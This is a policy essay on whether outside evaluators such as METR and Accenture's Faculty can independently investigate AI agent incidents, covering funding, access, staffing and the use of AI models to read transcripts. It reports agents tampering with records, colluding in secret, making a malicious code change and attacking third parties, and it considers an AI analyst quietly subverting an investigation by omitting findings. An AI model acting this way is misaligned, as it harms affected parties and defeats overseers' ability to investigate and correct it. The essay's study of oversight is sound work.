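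Even the easier option would be hard, because American officials would not want Chinese inspectors to read OpenAI's transcripts, which contain newly discovered weaknesses in other companies' software. China would have the same objection to American inspectors at Moonshot. Parallel inspection avoids this problem, since each country would examine its own developers and the foreign developers that sell there. The EU's AI Act already covers Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe.

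Aviation shows how far rival countries can cooperate under long-established rules. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators took part under Annex 13, and the NTSB's laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders. But three years later, China had still not published a final report.

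## Whether evaluators who depend on companies can be independent

Until governments have inspectors of their own, the people who read a developer's transcripts after an incident will mostly be people the developer has let in. Critics doubt that METR is independent of the companies it examines, while Anthropic counts it among its "independent evaluators". Both sides treat independence as a single quality that an evaluator either has or lacks. It is easier to judge as six separate questions:

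1. Who selects the evaluator, and who can get rid of it?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who decides what the evaluator may examine?
4. Who controls what it publishes?
5. Do people move between the evaluator and the company, or do the two have other business together?
6. Did the evaluator have a part in the incident?

Contracts, accounts and employment histories answer most of these, so outsiders don't have to guess at anyone's character.

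Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out operational dependence on the company, as well as owning its shares or depending on it financially. This condition is demanding because an evaluator that needs a company's models, records and permission to do its work depends on that company even if someone else pays its staff.

### METR's money, staff and access

METR does well on the question of payment. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to mitigate conflicts and, in its assessments of companies,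 discloses any that remain.

Developers give METR a lot of free access to their models. METR could probably use donations to pay for access to publicly available models, but only the developers can provide unreleased models and raw chains of thought.

The rule on donations also covers employees but not investors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The criticism has some basis. Jane Street has invested in Anthropic, and METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Such donors could lose money if a METR report damaged Anthropic. There is no sign that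 any of them has tried to influence METR's reports, and Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and some of its other staff used to work for developers. One of them, Rif A. Saurous, spent many years at Google. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were held to the standards of accounting, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

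That fairly describes the accounting standard, but accounting is a large profession, so a firm can easily find someone who has never met the client. Most people who can make sense of an agent's transcripts have worked in the same few places. It would be more practical to keep individuals with close ties off a particular investigation. Readers could check this if each report listed the relevant ties of the people who wrote it. If an evaluator discloses only that "some" staff have such ties, readers can't tell whether those staff worked on the report.

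METR is weakest on the first question, since each developer decides whether to give it access. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its announcements, included seven pieces of work on Anthropic, three on OpenAI, and none on any other single developer. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would lose access to the company that most of its published work on individual developers is about, however much money METR had.

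METR runs agents in its own tests, so it could have had an incident of its own, but it has reported none so far. On 31 August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and that a more detailed update would follow soon. The list of updates contains no follow-up through 5 November. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so METR's initial scan is only moderately reassuring.

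### Concessions in the Frontier Risk Report

METR has been unusually open about how its reliance on companies affects its work. The companies covered in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had no right to approve the text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but it still made several concessions to the companies.

One was the silent exit option, which a company could use for any reason until it had approved the non-public information that METR wanted to include. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

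Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so a number of interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it set the high bar, like the exit option, because it needs good working relationships. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

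These choices are defensible for a first survey of the whole industry, because nobody should publish a claim they can't support, and some companies might not have joined without an exit option. The same choices would do much more damage in an investigation of an incident. Investigators who have six days and no power to demand records will often suspect that a manager ignored a warning but be unable to prove it. Claims about managers are among the most unflattering an investigator can make and the hardest to prove, so they would be among the first to be dropped. Comparisons matter too, since the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic learned a good deal about Mythos 5 by putting other models in the same situation.

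METR's October principles would correct some of this, but companies also have influence beyond their formal rights. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI in the Biden administration, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*).

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

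METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on. The most striking is the review of 20 October, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A reassurance that depends on a model's limits may not hold for the next model. They also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

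Anthropic let that last point stand, although a company trying to protect its image would have had good reason to cut it, since readers could not have learned it any other way.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research and development. Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response. METR then published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix listing the differences between the two, so readers could see what METR thought before the company responded.

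So METR's main conclusions seem to have survived the pressure, at least in the published reviews, and the known concessions concern details, redactions and tone. That record is creditable, but it is weaker evidence of independence in incident investigations. In the October review, which METR itself calls relatively lightweight, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, and criticizing a company's reasoning is less threatening than criticizing its conduct. Small details can also be the most important findings in an investigation, since a single message showing that someone decided to continue a test may matter more than anything the investigators conclude about the model.

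### Accenture and Faculty

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work over the next five years.

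Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, citing its importance and urgency, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that announcing both at once is awkward. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, and nobody has yet set up a pooled fund for it to use. But Anthropic had an alternative to paying an evaluator, because METR was then discussing embedded evaluation that METR would fund itself.

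Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture helps large organisations adopt AI, including Claude, so a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them in any way that depends on what they find. The letter also calls for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatures, including Geoffrey Hinton's.

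Nothing public suggests that Accenture breaks the conditions on ownership or on payment tied to findings. It does seem to break the condition on commercial business, unless the joint business group is too small to count as significant. The letter does not object to payment as such, and some evaluators think payment is healthy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as evaluators in larger and better-established industries do. Apollo has a point, because an evaluator that relies on donations has to keep its donors interested.

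Accenture's size could help protect Faculty's independence, but it may not be enough. Anthropic's fees must be a small part of Accenture's income, and it could afford to lose them. The same was true of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and that was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled the account had far more at stake than the firm as a whole. Something similar could happen at Accenture if the people who manage the Anthropic relationship have any say over Faculty.

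Faculty's right to publish was also unsettled in October. In September, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

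Faculty is a new embedded evaluator at Anthropic, so the right of approval presumably applies to it. Anthropic selects and pays Faculty, does other business with its parent company and, if the right applies, can stop it from publishing. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty may well do good technical work that helps Anthropic find faults, but it should not investigate an incident on the public's behalf on these terms.

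### Evaluators whose own tests went wrong

Irregular, the company that built the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, could not credibly investigate them, however good its engineers are, because an investigator has to establish Irregular's own share of the blame. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest, so it had good reason to call in METR.

Public institutes can have this problem too. The government funds the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute investigated an incident in its own faulty test. It was right to ask METR for an independent review. However, METR lists the institute among its donors, so the institute helps to fund the organisation it asked to judge its mistake.

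The institute is one of METR's many donors, and METR would lose far more by being caught protecting it than by losing its support. Still, METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it cannot remove, and its review of the institute will show how well it follows that policy when the funder is not a company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Independence also depends on whether employees can talk to an evaluator without fear. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a spokesperson said they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

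Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would end up cutting corners on safety without outsiders knowing. OpenAI disputed this account, saying that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

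The public evidence does not show who is right, and the two accounts are partly compatible. An employee who shows an evaluator a confidential document may be both breaking a company rule and helping the evaluator do its job. Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling such material, but colleagues who can't tell whether the dismissals were for breaking the rule or for helping the evaluator will probably say nothing, to be safe.

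Both men had also worked for evaluators. When they led a 2025 paper on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. They later moved to a developer and lost their jobs there in a dispute that, by their account, arose from their contact with evaluators. Outsiders usually worry that evaluators will be lenient in the hope of a job at a developer, but people who make this move can also be valuable to an investigation because they know what an outsider needs to see.

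Existing law gives employees limited protection. California's SB 53 covers those who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not if they take the same concern to a private evaluator such as METR. A public inspector with legal powers would therefore have an advantage over a private evaluator, even if employees were more nervous about talking to the inspector.

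Developers could reduce the fear without new legislation by naming the evaluators staff may speak to and the kinds of material they may share. Anthropic has already encouraged its staff to share information with METR. Some measures under discussion in October would increase the fear. A source told Reuters that one idea was to have company employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked, to prevent leaks. Few people would criticise their manager to an evaluator while a company observer was in the room.

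### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Economists have run an experiment on the independence of environmental auditors, though no one has run one on AI evaluators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator decided who was qualified, but the factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor known to be strict could expect to lose customers.

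Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and a colleague describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator for two years and randomly selected 233 of 473 factories for a different system, in which factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing one. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random selection of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

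The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest improvement.

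Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported much more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditor's character. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluators. People who vouch for METR's integrity may be right about the individuals, but good terms of engagement would still be worth having, partly because the next evaluator may be less scrupulous.

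The Gujarat figures do not carry over to AI evaluators. The auditors there competed for fees in a market where accurate reports lost them business, whereas METR takes no fees and has published criticism that Anthropic could have blocked. Faculty is more like the Gujarat auditors, as is any company that hopes to profit from evaluation. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment rather than central payment or repeat measurements.

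The number of clients makes a bigger difference. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor who upset one could work for others. An AI evaluator has perhaps half a dozen possible clients in the United States, and METR has so far published company-specific work for only two of them. Random assignment would be less effective in such a small field, because an evaluator that was harsh on Anthropic this year might be asking it for access again next year. Reuters reported that developers have discussed preventing leaks by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make each evaluator dependent on a single client.

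Gujarat's auditors also measured a quantity that had a legal limit, and another engineer could repeat the measurement, whereas investigators have no agreed unit for how recklessly an agent reasoned. But a second team can check part of an investigation by drawing its own sample of transcripts or repeating some of the replays. This second check may be the easiest part of the experiment to copy because it doesn't change who selects or pays the first team, though the company would have to let a few more people see confidential material.

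Finally, the auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could shut a factory down, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest reading. No American regulator with similar powers receives METR's reports. Better terms for evaluators might therefore make reports more truthful but do less to change companies' behaviour than they did in Gujarat.

### Pooled money, fixed terms and assignment

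*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund much like the one in Gujarat. Frontier developers would pay into it, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, so no evaluator would be paid by the company it was examining.

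Capital spending is a questionable basis for the contributions. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so unless rent counted as capital spending, the cloud companies that own the data centres would pay most of the money. A voluntary fund would also be fragile, because its largest contributors could withdraw after a damaging report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, should provide the initial money. That would start the fund quickly but give the industry a good deal of influence over how it was set up.

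Pooled funding would most help evaluators that charge for their work, such as Faculty, and it might let more of them enter the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money, because evaluation needs a viable business model. The fund would do little for METR, which doesn't take money from AI companies and would have to decide whether a share of the fund counts as such money. METR depends on companies for access, which a fund can't provide unless the contributing companies also agree to admit whichever evaluator the fund selects.

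Fixed terms would address this more directly. A company could, for example, promise an evaluator two years of access and agree to end it early only for a stated reason, such as a leak. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding in the third month without risking the rest of its work. Under a short term that the company can choose to extend, like the one in METR's agreement on Anthropic's incidents, an evaluator may have to ask the company for more time while drafting its criticism.

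Koivula and Tlaie also want a maximum term, after which a different evaluator would take over. Companies listed in Britain must similarly change their audit firm after 20 years at most. Rotation prevents evaluators and companies from growing too close, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, which takes a long time, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. For now, it would make more sense to rotate people than organisations. American law already requires an audit firm's lead partner to leave a client's account after five years.

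Having a third party assign evaluators would change the most, because the company could no longer favour those it expected to be lenient. It could still object to a particular evaluator on stated grounds, for example because someone on the team held shares in a competitor. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing the organisations that verify developers' safeguards, but a licence alone may not be enough. Gujarat's auditors were also officially qualified, and most of their false reports stopped only when the factories no longer chose them. The bill would be stronger if a public official or an independent fund assigned the licensed organisations to developers.

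The European AI Office already has a power of this kind, because it can appoint experts whom the developer has not chosen. It might well consider METR, which already advises it. If appointed, METR would be using the Office's legal powers to examine Anthropic while six METR employees worked at Anthropic as the company's guests.

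## Whether a few small evaluators can do the work

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, and would be serving a regulator and a developer at the same time. Its website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. One of them is Ryan Greenblatt, who is also chief scientist at Redwood Research, so adding up evaluators' staff lists would count some people twice.

This small staff has taken on a lot since the summer. Six METR employees are at Anthropic, about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff if all six are on that list. METR also has Anthropic's four incidents to investigate and the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts to review. Between late September and early November, it published a test of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the results of its attack on OpenAI's monitoring. A staff shortage would be enough to explain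 why METR had published nothing on Anthropic's incidents by early December, though there may be another reason.

### Money and people

METR is no longer short of money. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable because donors may spread a commitment over several years. But even at $503,000, the highest salary METR was advertising, $71 million would cover the salaries of about 140 researchers for a year.

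Finding those researchers is harder. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire and that the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. METR had about 35 employees at the time. She has also written, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that recruitment depends partly on fundraising, because METR competes directly with developers whose pay keeps rising. These statements can both be true, because money lets METR make competitive offers but doesn't quickly increase the number of qualified researchers.

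METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive. It mentions strong interest from candidates, hires from leading doctoral programmes, contractors who became full-time staff and an experienced chief operating officer. But it is an update for supporters, which will naturally stress successes. Recent graduates are also unlikely to have seen how a frontier developer trains its models, which is the knowledge an incident investigation most often lacks.

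Most people with the expertise to do this work for the developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Some people leave developers for evaluators, as Barnes and her colleague Rif A. Saurous did. But evaluators lose people too, including two researchers who left Apollo Research and the UK institute and ended up at OpenAI.

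### Who else could investigate

Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Few of them do this kind of work. SecureBio, for example, tests what models know about biology, and Vals AI measures how well models perform in particular industries.

| Organisation | People | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time | $71 million in commitments over six months | Testing agents, reviewing risks, investigating incidents |
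| Vals AI | About 30, up from eight this year | $40 million funding round in August | Tests of industry-specific tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Testing and research for the British government |
| European AI Office | About 125 | European Commission budget | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Thousands | Tens of billions of dollars raised | Building frontier models |

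Only METR and Redwood have published an outside investigation of a developer's agent incident. The UK institute's work on Mythos 5 was at least as sophisticated, but it concerned the institute's own test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary testing agreements with five developers by May. Hatheway says it focuses mostly on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

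The supply of outside evaluators is growing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI has promised them relevant training data. METR and Redwood could not pursue that kind of question in August. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

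Demand is growing as well, and much of it is for testing. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, one fewer than agreed. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers also complain that they often share a single connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model can already do harm at that stage. The incidents of 2026 support his argument, but testing during training would require evaluators to work continuously instead of in bursts before each release.

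New laws will create more work. California's governor recently signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. The regular outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act would add more if Congress passed the bill in its original form.

By a rough estimate, METR could thoroughly investigate about twelve incidents a year. This assumes that each would take six people four months, as Apollo's assignment did, and that METR's 25 technical staff would do nothing else. METR's May report covered 44 incidents, and California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of agents more than 80 times. Most of those cases surely need far less than a full investigation, but someone independent would have to read enough about each one to know which ones.

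### The time needed to read 1,300 transcripts

The OpenAI investigation shows how much reading a single large incident can involve. Wijk and colleagues report that most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The estimate below assumes only one million tokens per transcript and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is normal for ordinary prose.

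- 1,300 transcripts × 1 million tokens = 1.3 billion tokens
- 1.3 billion tokens × 0.75 = 975 million words
- 975 million words ÷ 250 words a minute = 3.9 million minutes, or 65,000 hours

Three investigators working twelve hours a day for six days had 216 hours between them. Reading everything once would have taken about 300 times as long. In 216 hours, they could have read about four transcripts, and only if they skipped the interviews, the message board and writing the report.

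Most of these assumptions understate the investigators' work. Computer commands and the agents' clipped notes take longer to read than prose, and at three million tokens per transcript the total would rise to 195,000 hours. But much of a transcript is program output that an experienced reader can skip. If only 5% needed careful reading, the job would still take 3,250 hours, 15 times what was available.

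More staff would be of limited help. Fifty people working 40 hours a week would need about seven and a half months to read all the transcripts. Finishing in six days would take about 900 people, and no developer would let that many outsiders read its confidential records. Apollo's team will have roughly 4,000 hours at OpenAI, almost 20 times what the August investigators had, but could read only about 6% of those transcripts in that time, even if it did nothing else.

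Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs reaches a similar conclusion about the METR team at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable. The request is reasonable, but more agents produce more transcripts, and a developer can add agents much faster than anyone can hire investigators.

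### Leaving the reading to AI agents

The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. During their visits, OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough for Sol to read 1.3 billion tokens in a little over three minutes. The free use of Sol was worth less than 1% of METR's new commitments, so METR could have paid for it, but it could not have bought the special access. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis at first, and the company had to supply a version of Sol without them.

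The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with records or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, Sol picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their findings. The investigators read those write-ups and checked selected passages themselves, so they would probably never see an event that Sol had missed at the first step.

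Sol repeatedly made mistakes such as reporting nonexistent differences between datasets. In the search for agents that had thought of alerting a human, it returned ten cases, of which three to six were genuine. When the investigators asked for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also think the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, and the reading-time estimate supports this view.

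The investigators could check some results, such as when actions happened and who wrote messages, against other records. They had no similar way to check an agent's goals or how deceptive it had been, and Sol's tendency to believe claims too readily mattered most for those questions.

A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second investigator. One copy of Sol described the malicious change to Hugging Face's code too mildly. When the investigators asked another copy to review the change, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

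The investigators also had to consider that Sol, which had taken part in the attack, might deliberately mislead them. They did not notice it doing so, but worried that reading about agents working together in secret could prompt the analysts to do the same. A model trying to subvert an investigation could do so without lying, by leaving one finding out of a thousand pages of analysis or giving it a low rating, and this would look like an ordinary mistake.

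One safeguard is to use a model from a different developer, which would probably make different mistakes and have less reason to protect the agents under study, though it would not necessarily be more sceptical. One of Anthropic's monitors did far better at monitoring Mythos 5 when it could not read the chain of thought. Investigators could easily do something similar by having some of their AI analysts read only what the agents did, while others also read the reasoning.

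If investigators used a rival's model, OpenAI would also have to send its transcripts to the competitor's computers or let the competitor install the model on OpenAI's. Investigators could avoid this by running an openly available model inside the company, though it might be less capable. With either model, they would need a version that would process detailed accounts of hacking.

Investigators could also measure how much their AI analysts miss by planting examples of false records among the transcripts and counting how many the analysts find. METR and Redwood's first search for deception missed the real cases, and a test with planted examples might have revealed this two weeks earlier.

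People could read a random sample as well. A passage of 1,500 words takes about six minutes to read, so 300 passages would take 30 hours, which three people could fit into six days. If they found nothing that the AI analysts had missed, the investigators could be 95% confident that the analysts had missed something in no more than about 1% of all passages. That would be good evidence about common behaviour, but a rare event could still go unnoticed, because the full set contains about 650,000 passages and 1% of that is 6,500.

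### Few developers and one leading evaluator

Because the field has so few developers, one company's refusal to cooperate can remove much of the evidence. The UK institute compared eight models in its simulated attacks, five from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. If Anthropic had refused, the institute would have lost most of the comparison or had to use public versions with their safety filters on. Without other models to compare it with, investigators could easily have mistaken Mythos 5's fault for a general one.

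An industry with few producers can still be investigated. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, yet accident investigators can do their work because the law entitles them to the evidence. AI evaluators depend instead on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this dependence leads to short testing windows and limited access.

Having so few evaluators also means that several organisations rely on the same one. METR wrote most of the questions for the investigation at OpenAI, works inside Anthropic, is reviewing the UK institute's incident and advises the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If its methods have a blind spot, all of these organisations may share it. For example, METR's progress report concludes that monitoring models' written reasoning is likely to work, because the most advanced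 models need to reason in writing to do hard tasks. The evidence supports this for now, but if it stopped being true with a future model, organisations that had learned from METR might be slow to notice.

Having one organisation see so much also has advantages. METR has had access to internal models from four developers, so it can recognise a pattern that each developer would take for an isolated fault. Splitting METR into four smaller evaluators would lose that ability. It would be better to add a second organisation of similar depth that uses different methods and could repeat METR's most important analyses.

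Such an organisation would probably recruit from the same companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the firms. Apart from any conflict of interest, people who learned their trade at the same few developers may share assumptions about what an agent is likely to do. Evaluators need some colleagues with other backgrounds. A wiki moderator, for example, spotted the agents' posts on the German wiki.

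Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding. This would bring in people with other backgrounds. But she notes that companies often deny full access to organisations they have no relationship with, so the new institutes might have no transcripts to analyse.

### Whether more jurisdictions would add capacity

Inspections by several countries could make the shortage worse. If three governments each sent six specialists to investigate the same incident, they would need 18 people, almost three quarters of the number METR lists as technical staff. Governments already draw on the same experts. METR, for example, has done work for both Britain and the EU. The European AI Office's employees also handle matters such as copyright, so only some of them could work on agent incidents.

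But the British example also shows that a government can add to the supply of skilled evaluators. The UK institute built a large technical team in a few years. It published its experiments on Mythos 5 less than three months after the incident, and nobody at METR had to put other work aside to run them. Some of the institute's staff might otherwise have gone to METR or a developer, but a public body in London can also hire people who would not move to San Francisco or work for an American nonprofit.

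Much of an investigation does not require rare expertise. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions from server logs. Police forces and national cybersecurity agencies employ people who can do the same, and accident investigators know how to interview witnesses and establish who ignored a warning. Specialists who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour and can design a convincing replay are scarce, but a country without such specialists could still contribute useful people to a joint team.

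Governments would therefore gain most by dividing the work. In 2025 the data and testing company Scale AI suggested something similar for routine tests in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Developers would test a model once and could share the results with government institutes in ten countries. Scale AI stood to profit from this, but the company is right that building separate testing systems in every country would be slow and expensive.

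An incident investigation needs more repetition than a routine test because its most important conclusions depend on judgement. One team could collect the transcripts, check that they were complete and reconstruct the order of events. Two or more teams could then study the agents' motives independently, using different AI models to read the transcripts. If each government instead made its own request to the developer and started from the beginning, most of the extra inspectors would spend their time repeating the first team's work, which least needs a second opinion.

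## What outside inspectors can be shown

Having several teams study the same transcripts means showing them to more people. Developers resist this because the evidence that best explains a failure is often also what their rivals want. To find out why Mythos 5 kept treating a real person as simulated, an investigator would want to know which tasks Anthropic trained it on and how it scored the results. Another developer could use the same information to build a better model. A rival can also train its own model to imitate chains of thought, and transcripts of attacks may describe software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Foreign intelligence services would be interested in all of this material.

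### The November assessment

METR's November report on the speed of AI research at Anthropic shows how much of such evidence reaches the public. METR was not investigating an incident, but it was trying to answer the same kind of question about causes, namely what was making the research faster.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR saw data on training efficiency, computing power, headcount and the use of AI agents, and held about 15 interviews that left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well met METR often and did some of the analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. The Indian Express'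 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew them by names such as "Model 2" rather than Anthropic's internal names.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. It saw no obstacle that would clearly slow progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more detailed data.

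METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the full version, METR estimated how much of the acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms. In the public version, it could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but could not give the full breakdown. Readers learned much more about how fast Anthropic was moving than about why. If an incident report were redacted in a similar way, the public might learn that agents had attacked a company, but very little about what in their training had led to it.

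In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to move faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision. METR wrote that, as a result, the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

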